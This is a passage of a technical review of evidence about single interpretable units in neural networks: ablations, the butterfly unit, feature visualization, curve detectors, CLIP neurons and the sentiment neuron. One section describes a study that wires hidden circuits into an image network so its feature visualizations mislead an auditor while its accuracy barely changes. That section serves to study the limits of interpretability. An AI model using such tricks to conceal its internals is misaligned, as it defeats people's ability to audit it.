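Zhou and colleagues then removed units in groups. For each scene, they removed one unit at a time, always choosing the one whose removal would lower accuracy on that scene most. Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. They seem to have chosen the units and measured the drops in accuracy on the same photographs, which would make the drops look larger than they are.

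Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this by ranking the units on training photographs and measuring the damage from removing them on new ones. They studied a larger scene network, VGG-16, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. They scored each scene with a balanced test, which gives half the weight to photographs of that scene and half to all the others, so guessing gets 50%.

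| Units in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (guessing: 50%) | All 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 4 of the 512 units eliminates more than half of the network's advantage over guessing when it classifies ski resorts, and removing 20 eliminates nearly all of it. Accuracy on other scenes barely changes. The ski resort results are typical. Averaged over all 365 scenes, accuracy on the balanced test falls to 53.0% when a scene's 20 most important units are removed, but drops by just 3.6 points when only those 20 are kept.

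The ablation results strongly support the causal claim about small groups of units. They support the labels less strongly, because Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them did and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains are sensible labels for units that matter for ski resorts, but a layer can have units like these and still have many labelled units with little effect.

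In a second experiment, they chose units by label. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they set the 20 units that best matched trees to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees shrank by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. They also switched on 20 door units at chosen places in a picture. New doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The labels therefore predicted the effects of changing the units, as a causal claim requires. But nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

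### Why single ablations are hard to read

Suppose neurons A and B each output 2 for a dog and 0 for anything else, and the next layer classifies the input as a dog whenever A + B exceeds 1. If a researcher removes either neuron alone, the sum for a dog is still 2 and the network still recognises every dog. Ablating each neuron separately would suggest that neither matters, but removing both leaves the network unable to recognise any dog.

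In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, to recognize digits. It classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. Removing two neurons together did more damage than the two single removals added together. Removing one neuron lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, mostly on 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, while removing another lowered it by only 1.4. The easiest neuron to label was one whose removal mainly hurt recognition of the digit 1. Removing it lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, so it was moderately important.

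Larger networks can contain more duplicate units. *Frivolous Units* reports that wide image networks contain some units that can be deleted with little effect and others whose activations largely repeat those of other units. *Linking in Style* (2024) altered the units of an image classifier one at a time and found some that strongly affected a single class and a few that affected several. No single unit strongly affected the Border collie class, so the network must recognise that breed in some other way.

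Removing one of the newer kinds of unit can also have little effect on a network's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight learned features of an aircraft classifier, one at a time. The score for the correct aircraft fell slightly, by 0.098 on average, compared with almost nothing for random features, but the classifier's answer never changed. In a language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found a unit that distinguishes function words such as "the" from content words. Removing the unit barely changed the model's predictions, which the paper attributes to redundancy rather than irrelevance. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

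A single ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a unit plays a causal role. It does count against the claim that only that unit supplies certain information, because a network that works equally well without the unit must either get the information elsewhere or not use it.

### Training networks to do without selective units

Removing units in groups helps with redundancy, but it still damages a network that learned its task with those units in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed the training instead. A network learns by adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. They used

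loss = classification error − α × average selectivity,

where the selectivity is the one defined by Morcos and colleagues, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. If α is −1, an average selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so the network has a reason to lower it. A positive α rewards selectivity. The output layer was exempt, since its units have to stand for classes.

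On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, an 18-layer network scored 51.57% without the penalty. With α at −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. A heavier penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12, and the network was still as accurate as without a penalty. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network could lose selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested on Tiny ImageNet, to about 25% with the largest reward. Each setting had 20 training runs, so luck in the starting weights is unlikely to explain these results.

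Penalising selectivity in single units could in principle shift it to other directions. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the rotation that maximised selectivity. Even after this search, the penalised networks were less selective overall, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they found hardly changed with the penalty. The networks may therefore still have kept class information in a few directions in those layers, where people usually look for object detectors.

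These results show that a network can learn to classify images well with much less selective units. They don't rule out that an ordinary network uses its selective units, and the ski resort experiment is good evidence that it uses some of them. The results also concern only selectivity for classes, so a network with a heavy penalty might still have units for wheels or fur, as long as each responds to many classes about equally.

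Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, partly revised the earlier conclusions in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet and found that selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell back in the early and middle layers. Strongly penalizing selectivity in those layers from the start of training made the network clearly less accurate, but the same penalty did little harm if it began after the first pass. In the finished network, removing the most selective units from these layers did less damage than removing random ones, as in the 2018 study, but in the last block of layers it did more. Selective units in the early and middle layers therefore seem to be left over from early training, while those near the output help the finished network classify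 images.

### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues asked how well single units work as detectors. They ran AlexNet on the ImageNet training photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers. For one of these units, fc6.1199 (number 1199 in the first fully connected layer), 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75% rule from the 2014 study of scene networks.

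The collection contains 1,241 monarch butterflies, so those 59 are less than 5% of them. Even a perfect butterfly detector could have only 60 butterflies in its top 60 images, so the low percentage shows only how little of the unit's behaviour the list covers. It doesn't show how the unit responds to the other 1,182. The full range of activations is more informative, with butterflies at every level and 72 that don't activate the unit at all.

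Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more than any image from outside the class does. The highest share in any of the three layers was 8%, for another monarch unit. The test is strict, because a single odd photograph among 720,000 can greatly lower a unit's score. Still, a unit would have to score much higher to count as a detector in the everyday sense.

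For each unit, they found the threshold with the highest "informedness", which is the hit rate (the share of a category's photographs above the threshold) minus the false-alarm rate (the share of other photographs above it). The best unit, again for monarch butterflies, reached 0.91. They report that more than 99% of the photographs above its threshold were not of monarchs, and that the equivalent figure was at least 96% for every unit.

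### What the false alarms amount to

Monarch butterflies make up 1,241 of the 721,536 photographs, or about 1 in 580. A unit that detected 95% of them and fired on 4% of the other photographs would have an informedness of 0.91. It would fire on 1,179 butterflies and 28,812 other photographs, so about 96% of the photographs above its threshold would not be butterflies. If the set had equal numbers of butterflies and other photographs, about 96% of those above the same threshold would be butterflies.

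The figure of "more than 99%" can't be quite right either. With an informedness of 0.91, the unit's false-alarm rate is at most 9%, and it is that high only if the unit responds to every butterfly. It would then respond to 1,241 butterflies and about 64,800 other photographs, so 98% of its responses would be wrong. The same figure is also slightly too high for fc6.1199, which has an informedness of 0.82. Because 72 butterflies leave that unit at zero, its hit rate can't exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero, so its false-alarm rate is at most about 12% and at most 98.7% of its responses are wrong. Part of the problem is that Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of non-butterfly photographs above the threshold, but also use the term for the share of photographs above the threshold that don't show butterflies, which may be ten times as high for the best unit.

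Nearly all of this figure comes from the rarity of butterflies, which matters more than whether it is 98% or 99%. The best unit is at least 11 times as likely to exceed its threshold on a monarch as on another photograph, which is useful to the next layer because that layer combines many units. Suppose three units each had 95% hits and 4% false alarms, and made their mistakes independently. A photograph that activated one of them would have a 4% chance of showing a monarch. If it activated two, the chance would be 49%, and if it activated all three, 96%. Real units share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. A network can therefore recognise butterflies well using units that are individually poor detectors, which also fits the finding that each scene depends on a group of units.

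A weaker version of the criticism still holds. A unit that detected 95% of the monarchs would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% to be right half the time it fired. No unit achieved this, since none had an informedness above 0.91. Unit fc6.1199 is almost always right at a high threshold but misses most butterflies. Lowering the threshold lets it detect most of them, but then nearly all its detections are wrong. The unit may respond to something monarchs often have, such as a pattern of orange and black, in which case "butterfly" is the wrong name for it.

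Balanced accuracy can also hide a high share of false positives. Bau and colleagues tested an aeroplane unit from their scene network on ImageNet, where it distinguished two classes of aeroplane from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy. If its false positive and false negative rates are equal, it responds to 14.4% of photographs without aeroplanes. The two classes, out of 1,000, make up about 0.2% of the photographs, so only about 1% of the unit's responses across ImageNet would be correct. This makes it useless as an aeroplane detector, although its balanced accuracy is respectable for a unit that was not trained to find aeroplanes.

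### Bus units and synthetic images

Because AlexNet was an old network by 2020, Gale and colleagues also checked 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in three newer networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from three bus classes. No unit had more than 58 buses among its top 100 photographs, and several had none. The best units were still far above the 0.3% expected by chance, and some of the other photographs may have had a bus in the background. But none of the 49 units would have passed the 75% rule, even though all of them had passed the overlap test.

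They also synthesised images to activate each unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers viewed 100 of these images per unit and said whether they could see a common object, animal or place. At least 80% of them said yes for only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and 3.1% of those in the next layer, compared with 59.3% in the output layer. The volunteers were told to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so these figures estimate how many units look like object detectors, and many of the other units may have a simpler meaning. Even when the volunteers agreed, other measures could give a different result. One unit's synthetic images looked like dogs and its most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the selectivity formula assigned it to computer monitors.

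### Which claims about object detectors survived

The top-response claim holds for units such as fc6.1199, whose top images are nearly all of one kind, but not for some units that Network Dissection named, such as the bus units.

These tests narrowed the claim that single units are object detectors. Units in the image classifiers tested respond more to their objects than to other things, often much more, but researchers who measured whole ranges of activation found no hidden unit that separates an object class from everything else. Gale and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to recall lists of words, in which some units did separate one letter or word perfectly from all the others.

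The causal claim holds for small groups of units, but only in a narrower form for single units. Some single units matter a great deal for a few classes, many matter for none of the classes measured, and selectivity only weakly predicts which units matter. Newer studies support the claim for groups. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, while suppressing regions selective for bodies, scenes or objects barely affected it. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found the same pattern in an audio network, where switching off neurons specific to certain musical genres affected those genres more than switching off random neurons did.

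The claim that units and concepts match exclusively was already in doubt by 2018, and the ablations weakened it further. Removing 20 tree units did not eliminate trees, and the units in the scene network that best matched a concept tended to be important for many scenes.

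## Synthetic images, curve detectors and multimodal neurons, 2017 to 2024

A photograph that activates a unit also shows things that have no effect on it. If the photographs that most activate a butterfly unit all show monarchs on purple flowers, nobody can tell whether the unit responds to the wings, the flowers or the combination. One way around this, called feature visualization, is to compute an image from scratch that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Feature visualization was part of the evidence for two well-known claims, one about neurons for curves and one about neurons for people and ideas.

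### Computing an image for a unit

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method as a loop that starts from random noise:

1. Run the image through the network and record the unit's activation.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives, for every pixel and colour, how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Change every value a little, in proportion to its gradient, and start again.

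Each step changes the image *x* to *x* + η∇*a*(*x*), where *a* is the activation and η sets the step size. Suppose an image has only two pixels, *p* and *q*, and the activation is 2*p* − *q*. The gradient is then (2, −1). With η = 0.1, one step turns the image (0.5, 0.5) into (0.7, 0.4), and the activation rises from 0.5 to 1. In a real network the gradient depends on the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

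Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a unit produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate it strongly but look like nothing in a photograph. Researchers keep the image legible in three main ways. They can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also suppresses genuine edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They can also restrict the search to images generated by a second network trained on real pictures. The third method gives the most realistic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the second network.

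Optimizing an image to activate a unit usually produces a single extreme example, which can mislead. For one unit in InceptionV1, an ImageNet network from 2014, the result looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit most also pointed to texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. For another unit, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars.

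Each feature in a synthetic image is there because it raised the unit's activation or because a constraint favoured it. The method can therefore distinguish features that make a unit respond from features that merely tend to appear alongside them. Researchers often call this causal evidence, but it concerns only what activates the unit, so it can't establish what causes the network's behaviour.

### What people learn from the pictures

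If synthetic images explain a unit, someone who has studied them should be able to predict how it responds to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested this on experts and lay people. Each participant saw reference images for a unit, then had to tell which of two new photographs activated it strongly and which weakly. Participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65% and 73%.

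If people either know the answer or guess, 82% accuracy means that they know it 64% of the time, and 65% accuracy means 30%, so the synthetic images do carry information. This result is more favorable than the AlexNet test, in which few units had synthetic images that looked like a common object, probably because people can match a texture without being able to name it. Natural reference images had an advantage because they resemble the photographs in the test. But the purpose is to predict responses to photographs, and a simple list of top photographs worked better for that. The advantage held in most layers, for units picked at random as well as by hand. The test photographs came from the extremes, so the test didn't measure whether either kind of image helps people predict middling activations.

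*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images are better than natural photographs at showing people which part of an image matters to a unit. Crowd workers and experts saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. People who saw no reference images were right about 60% of the time, presumably because the version that leaves the main object visible is usually a good guess. Synthetic images raised this to about 68%, and natural photographs and other simple alternatives raised it to 66% or 67%. The advantage claimed for synthetic images, that they isolate causes, was therefore too small to detect.

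Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether individual units are easier to interpret in larger and more accurate networks. They collected more than 120,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. They found no benefit from larger models or larger datasets. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some of the latest seemed harder. Much of the best work on single image neurons concerns InceptionV1, so the success of that work may be a poor guide to newer networks.

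### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the pictures can be entirely wrong about a unit. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. A third unit, *E*, is a classifier trained to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for any image that occurs during feature visualization. That is an easy distinction, because the visualization starts as noise and never looks quite natural. With a large constant *k*, the circuit amounts to

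*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*), *C* = max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)), *A* = *B* + *C*.

Take *k* = 100 and a photograph of feathers for which *F* is 8 and *D* is 0. Since *E* is 1, *B* is max(0, −100) = 0 and *C* is 8, so the new unit *A* outputs 8, the same as *F*. During feature visualization *E* is 0, which sets *C* to 0 and leaves *A* equal to *D*, so the gradient leads to a picture of a doughnut. The researchers gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, which scrambled all the pictures but lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make a unit's picture the Mona Lisa.

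A second trick, which needs no classifier, relies on synthetic images pushing units far beyond the activations that photographs produce. An added filter can be inactive on every photograph and dominate only at those extremes. Geirhos and colleagues used it on another network, ResNet-50, to make the synthetic images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Someone who wanted to hide a unit's function from an auditor could do the same, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

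For that, they tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They took the synthetic images for the output units, whose classes are known, and compared the activations that these images and photographs cause in every earlier layer. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two-thirds of the layers, a photograph of a cat and the synthetic image for "cat" scored close to 0, about the same as photographs of a cat and an aeroplane. Similarity rose only in the last third.

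This is good evidence that a network processes the synthetic image for a class differently from a photograph it assigns to the same class. It is weaker evidence about hidden units, which the check didn't cover, and especially about units in early layers, because little processing happens before them.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that knowing exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, guarantees little about its activation for a new image. If we know nothing else about the network, we can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the two activations, or even that we can tell which extreme the new activation is closer to. For example, a unit that responds only to brightness and outputs 0 for black and 1 for white might stay at 0 until the image is almost white, or jump to 1 as soon as the image is no longer black.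 A mid-grey image gives 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, although the extremes are the same. A guarantee requires strong prior knowledge, such as knowing that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number.

The theorem concerns the worst case. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and Borowski's participants predicted activations well above chance. The theorem does show, however, that the picture cannot be treated as proof. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to form a hypothesis about a unit and other methods to confirm it.

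One way to check a neuron's proposed name is to generate new images from the name alone and see whether they activate the neuron. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, measuring how often the generated images activated the neuron strongly. The photographs that most activated one neuron had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Images generated from the first name activated it strongly 98% of the time, and images from the second 26%. Across a layer of ResNet-50, names from Network Dissection averaged 45%, and names from the best of the other earlier methods averaged 58%. Ji and colleagues' own names reached 86%, but the comparison is partly circular because their method leaves out neurons without a distinctive response and removes names that fail the check. The low scores for the older names are more informative, although some may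 be low because the generator draws a concept differently from the photographs the network learned from.

### Curve detectors

Curves are much easier to draw for an experiment than complex features such as beards. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose curves as a test case for the view that networks consist of meaningful parts, which they knew many researchers doubted. They studied neurons in 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, and gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) reported many of the experiments on the ten curve detectors in 3b in detail.

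| Evidence | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Computed images from noise, including deliberately varied ones | Curves every time |
| Photographs | Sampled images from the whole range of activations | Clear curves at the top, flawed or misaligned ones lower down |
| Drawn curves | Varied the orientation, radius, colour and filling | Strong responses near one orientation, whatever the colour |
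| Rotation | Turned photographs that activate one neuron | Its activation fades as the next neuron's rises |
| Incoming weights | Traced what excites and inhibits each neuron | Excitation from earlier curve detectors at similar orientations, inhibition from opposing ones |
| Outgoing weights | Looked at which later neurons depend on them | Detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Hand-written weights | Built curve neurons without any training | Responses close to those of the trained neurons |

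The last and most unusual test was to build the neurons by hand. If a neuron's weights explain its behaviour, setting them by hand according to that explanation should reproduce the behaviour. The trained neurons detect short pieces of curve, each at the right angle for its place along the arc. The researchers wrote a program that used this plan, and no training data, to set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same team, reports that the hand-made neurons approximate the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. A mistaken account of the mechanism would probably fail this test. However, the comparison doesn't show what InceptionV1 would lose without its curve neurons, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

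Cammarata and colleagues also split their claim into parts that could be disproved separately, which made it easier to attack than the simple claim "this is a curve neuron". They argued that curves themselves, not something that accompanies them, activate the neurons. They also argued that the neurons respond to many sorts of curve, have no important second function, and together cover all orientations.

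The weakest evidence is for how well a single neuron separates curves from everything else in ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The activations of the neuron the researchers studied most closely separated these groups well. But that neuron is active in 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images with curves also seem to activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers gave no figures for misses and false alarms, saying that labelling errors would dominate them.

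They reported instead that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation. This measure gives strong responses more weight. If a neuron outputs 100 for one image with a curve and 1 for each of 80 images without, the image with the curve accounts for 100/180, or 56%, of the total, even though 80 of the 81 images that activate the neuron are false alarms. The team also used a technique that visualizes the earlier neurons responsible for an activation, and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in some of the doubtful images. Many of those earlier neurons detect curves themselves, so the technique may be biased toward showing curves.

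Drawn curves give stronger evidence about the curve neuron than photographs do, because they don't depend on how common curves are in a collection and they let the researchers vary one property at a time. On photographs alone, the neuron might look a little like the butterfly unit in AlexNet, reliable at high activations and doubtful at lower ones. Drawings near a neuron's preferred orientation produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corner became rounder. The experiments also exposed a defect, which was that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

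### Curves in other hands

Olah and colleagues saw curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet and two other kinds of network, but called their evidence across networks anecdotal. There are still few independent replications.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024), with feedback from Olah, trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and repeated the test with drawn curves. Several of the learned directions closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations for which there was no neuron. Cammarata and colleagues had noticed these gaps and thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, helped to fill them. Gorton found that one such neuron breaks down mainly into two single-curve directions and a double one. When she trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the double direction shrank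 and the single ones grew, so the double direction was probably an artefact. The original claim that the neurons cover every orientation was therefore slightly too strong, because the network represents the missing curves in combinations of neurons.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches. These detectors were also autoencoder directions. Those in the second layer each responded to a particular angle and together covered the whole circle. In every layer, human raters in a blind comparison found such directions easier to interpret than single neurons. The findings support the idea that image networks of different designs learn to detect curves, but not that they use one neuron per orientation.

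In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) question whether separate curve detectors are the right description even in InceptionV1. They trained an autoencoder that learns groups of directions, and one group of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's activations traced a closed loop.

A simplified version shows how one loop could produce ten neurons. Suppose the network stores an orientation θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle. A neuron that reads this pair along the direction φ receives cos(θ − φ). If it subtracts 0.8 and replaces negative results with zero, it responds only to curves within about 37 degrees of φ. Ten of these neurons, spaced 36 degrees apart, would look like a family of ten detectors, though the same circle could also supply twenty. The loop in InceptionV1 is more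 complicated: only 59% of its variation completes one turn per rotation of the curve, while 18% completes two and 12% three. The part that turns twice is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, which could explain why some curve neurons in earlier layers also respond weakly to curves at the opposite orientation.

Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so its revision of the 2020 work is not an independent test. It leaves intact the 2020 measurements and the claim that each neuron responds to curves near its own orientation, but it weakens the case for treating these ten neurons as the network's basic units for curves. Overall, the curve claim has held up better than most. The main reason seems to be that it concerned a simple shape, a few layers from the pixels, which the researchers could draw in any variation. That also limits how far the result applies to neurons for cats or for honesty.

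### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with text from 400 million captioned pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) reported that some neurons near the end of the part of CLIP that processes images respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. A "Spider-Man" neuron, for example, responds to people in the costume, to comic-book drawings and to a picture of the word "spider". These neurons resemble the human cells recorded in 2005, one of which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

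Goh and colleagues did not claim that each neuron represents only one thing. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders, and a neuron for Donald Trump also responds, though more weakly, to political associates such as Mike Pence.

The causal evidence in "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" (2021) came mostly from writing on pictures. The researchers trained a simple classifier to name ImageNet classes from CLIP's neurons. For the class "piggy bank", the classifier gave a large weight to a finance neuron that dollar signs activate. When the researchers drew dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, the classifier's answer changed to "piggy bank", as the weight predicted. In a related demonstration, CLIP identified a Granny Smith apple with 85.6% confidence, but answered "iPod" with 99.7% confidence when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod" stuck to it.

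The poodle example is the better evidence because the researchers could predict the mistake from a particular neuron. But dollar signs change the activations of many neurons at once. Isolating the finance neuron's effect would require setting its activation directly without changing the photograph.

Another explanation for the apple result is that CLIP simply reads the label. In *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) confirmed that CLIP's image encoder matches pictures of words with scenes the words describe, as one would expect if writing and objects activate the same neurons. But the encoder also matched pictures of nonsense words with their spelling well, even though nonsense words have no concept to share. They also partly separated the directions for spelling from the rest. Some of CLIP's confusion between labels and objects may therefore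 have little to do with neurons for concepts.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied vision-transformer versions of CLIP. They measured how each neuron affects the output through later layers, and found that each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The neurons were therefore selective, but many combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. The researchers used these combinations to generate images that CLIP misclassified, so the additional concepts do affect the model's output.

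Independent work supports the general finding that some units in CLIP respond to a subject across photographs, drawings and text. The idea that such a unit carries only one concept turned out to be wrong, though the units' discoverers never held a strict version of it. No independent team seems to have published a re-test of the Spider-Man, Trump or finance neurons that measures error rates over their full range of activation or ablates them directly, so their accuracy as detectors and their causal effects remain untested.

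## The sentiment neuron and other cells in recurrent language models, 2015 to 2026

Unlike an image network, which receives the whole picture at once, a recurrent language model receives text one character or word at a time, so it has to store anything it will need later. To predict the end of a quotation, for instance, it needs a record that one has begun. Researchers can often work out what a model must store and then look for the unit that stores it.

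### Cells for quotation marks and line length

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the source code of Linux. They mostly studied LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), in which each unit, called a cell, holds a number *c* from one character to the next. At every character the cell computes

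new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × *g*,

where *g* is the proposed new content, between −1 and 1, and *f* and *i* are "gates" between 0 and 1 that depend on the current character and the network's previous state. With *f* at 1 and *i* at 0, the cell keeps its value. With *f* at 0 and *i* at 1, it replaces the value with *g*. A cell could therefore track quotations by storing 1 at the opening mark, keeping it until the closing mark and then storing −1.

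Karpathy and colleagues looked for such cells by colouring passages of text by the value of one cell at a time. One cell was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Another started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Others tracked comments in code, conditions of "if" statements or the depth of indentation. Colouring a passage shows what a cell does at every character, so it is better evidence than a list of top-activating examples. But they published only a few chosen passages, without error rates.

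Most cells had no such pattern. The paper doesn't give the share that did, but Karpathy informally estimated it at about 5%, which would be about 26 cells in a network of 512. He judged this by eye, and some of the remaining cells may have a clear meaning only in combination.

The quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although training could not directly teach the network links longer than 100 characters. A gate *f* of 0.99 would leave a tenth of the stored value after 230 characters, so the gate must have stayed closer to 1, or the cell must have renewed its value. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that the cell learned from short quotations and then worked on longer ones too.

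They compared their networks with a model that predicts each character from the previous 20. The LSTM was much better at predicting closing brackets and the line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, so something in the network must keep track of the position in the line. They didn't ablate any individual cells, so whether the line-length cell does this alone, or at all, is untested.

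### A neuron for the tone of a review

The best-known unit in a recurrent language model is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews for about a month. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character, and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

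They then ran labelled reviews through the finished network, recorded its 4,096 values after the last character, and used them to train a simple classifier to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews. A penalty on the size of the classifier's weights pushed those of unhelpful units towards zero, and one unit's weight stood out from the rest.

On IMDB film reviews, this unit's values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. An earlier method trained directly on labelled text had scored 91.87%.

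The sentiment neuron has an informedness of about 0.85, slightly below the 0.91 of the best butterfly unit in AlexNet. It seems a far better detector than the butterfly units mainly because half the IMDB reviews are favourable, while butterflies are rare.

Because the gap was only 0.58 points, Radford and colleagues suggested that the unit represents "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". The small gap doesn't establish this, because a network could store sentiment twice, once in a single unit and once spread over a hundred others. Adding either set to the other would then barely improve a classifier. To find out how much sentiment information the other units contain, researchers have to remove the single unit.

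The researchers also tested the unit's effect on the text the model writes. They fixed its value at 1 or −1 throughout and printed five random samples for each setting. The model wrote "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money" with it at −1. The negative samples sometimes included favourable sentences, and one begins "Great little item." The change in tone is easy to see, which supports the causal claim, but ten samples are too few to show how often the tone changes or whether fixing some other unit would have a similar effect.

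### The other 4,095 units

Two years later, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest ran the missing test on four collections of reviews. They removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs, retrained the classifier and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier that used only the neuron.

| Inputs to the classifier | SST (sentences from film reviews) | MR (short film reviews) | CR (customer reviews) | IMDB (full film reviews) |
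|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 points. On SST, the classifier gets about two more sentences right without it, which is too few to support Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that the neuron can hinder a classifier. The other 4,095 units together are more accurate than the neuron alone on all four collections, although the difference is small on IMDB.

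A classifier doesn't need all 4,095 other units either. Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each with 100 units chosen at random, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. Only about 2% of such random selections include the neuron, so its presence can't explain this result. It shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the network, but because it compares 100 units with one, it doesn't show that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. When units were compared individually, a few others rivalled the neuron, but many were poor predictors.

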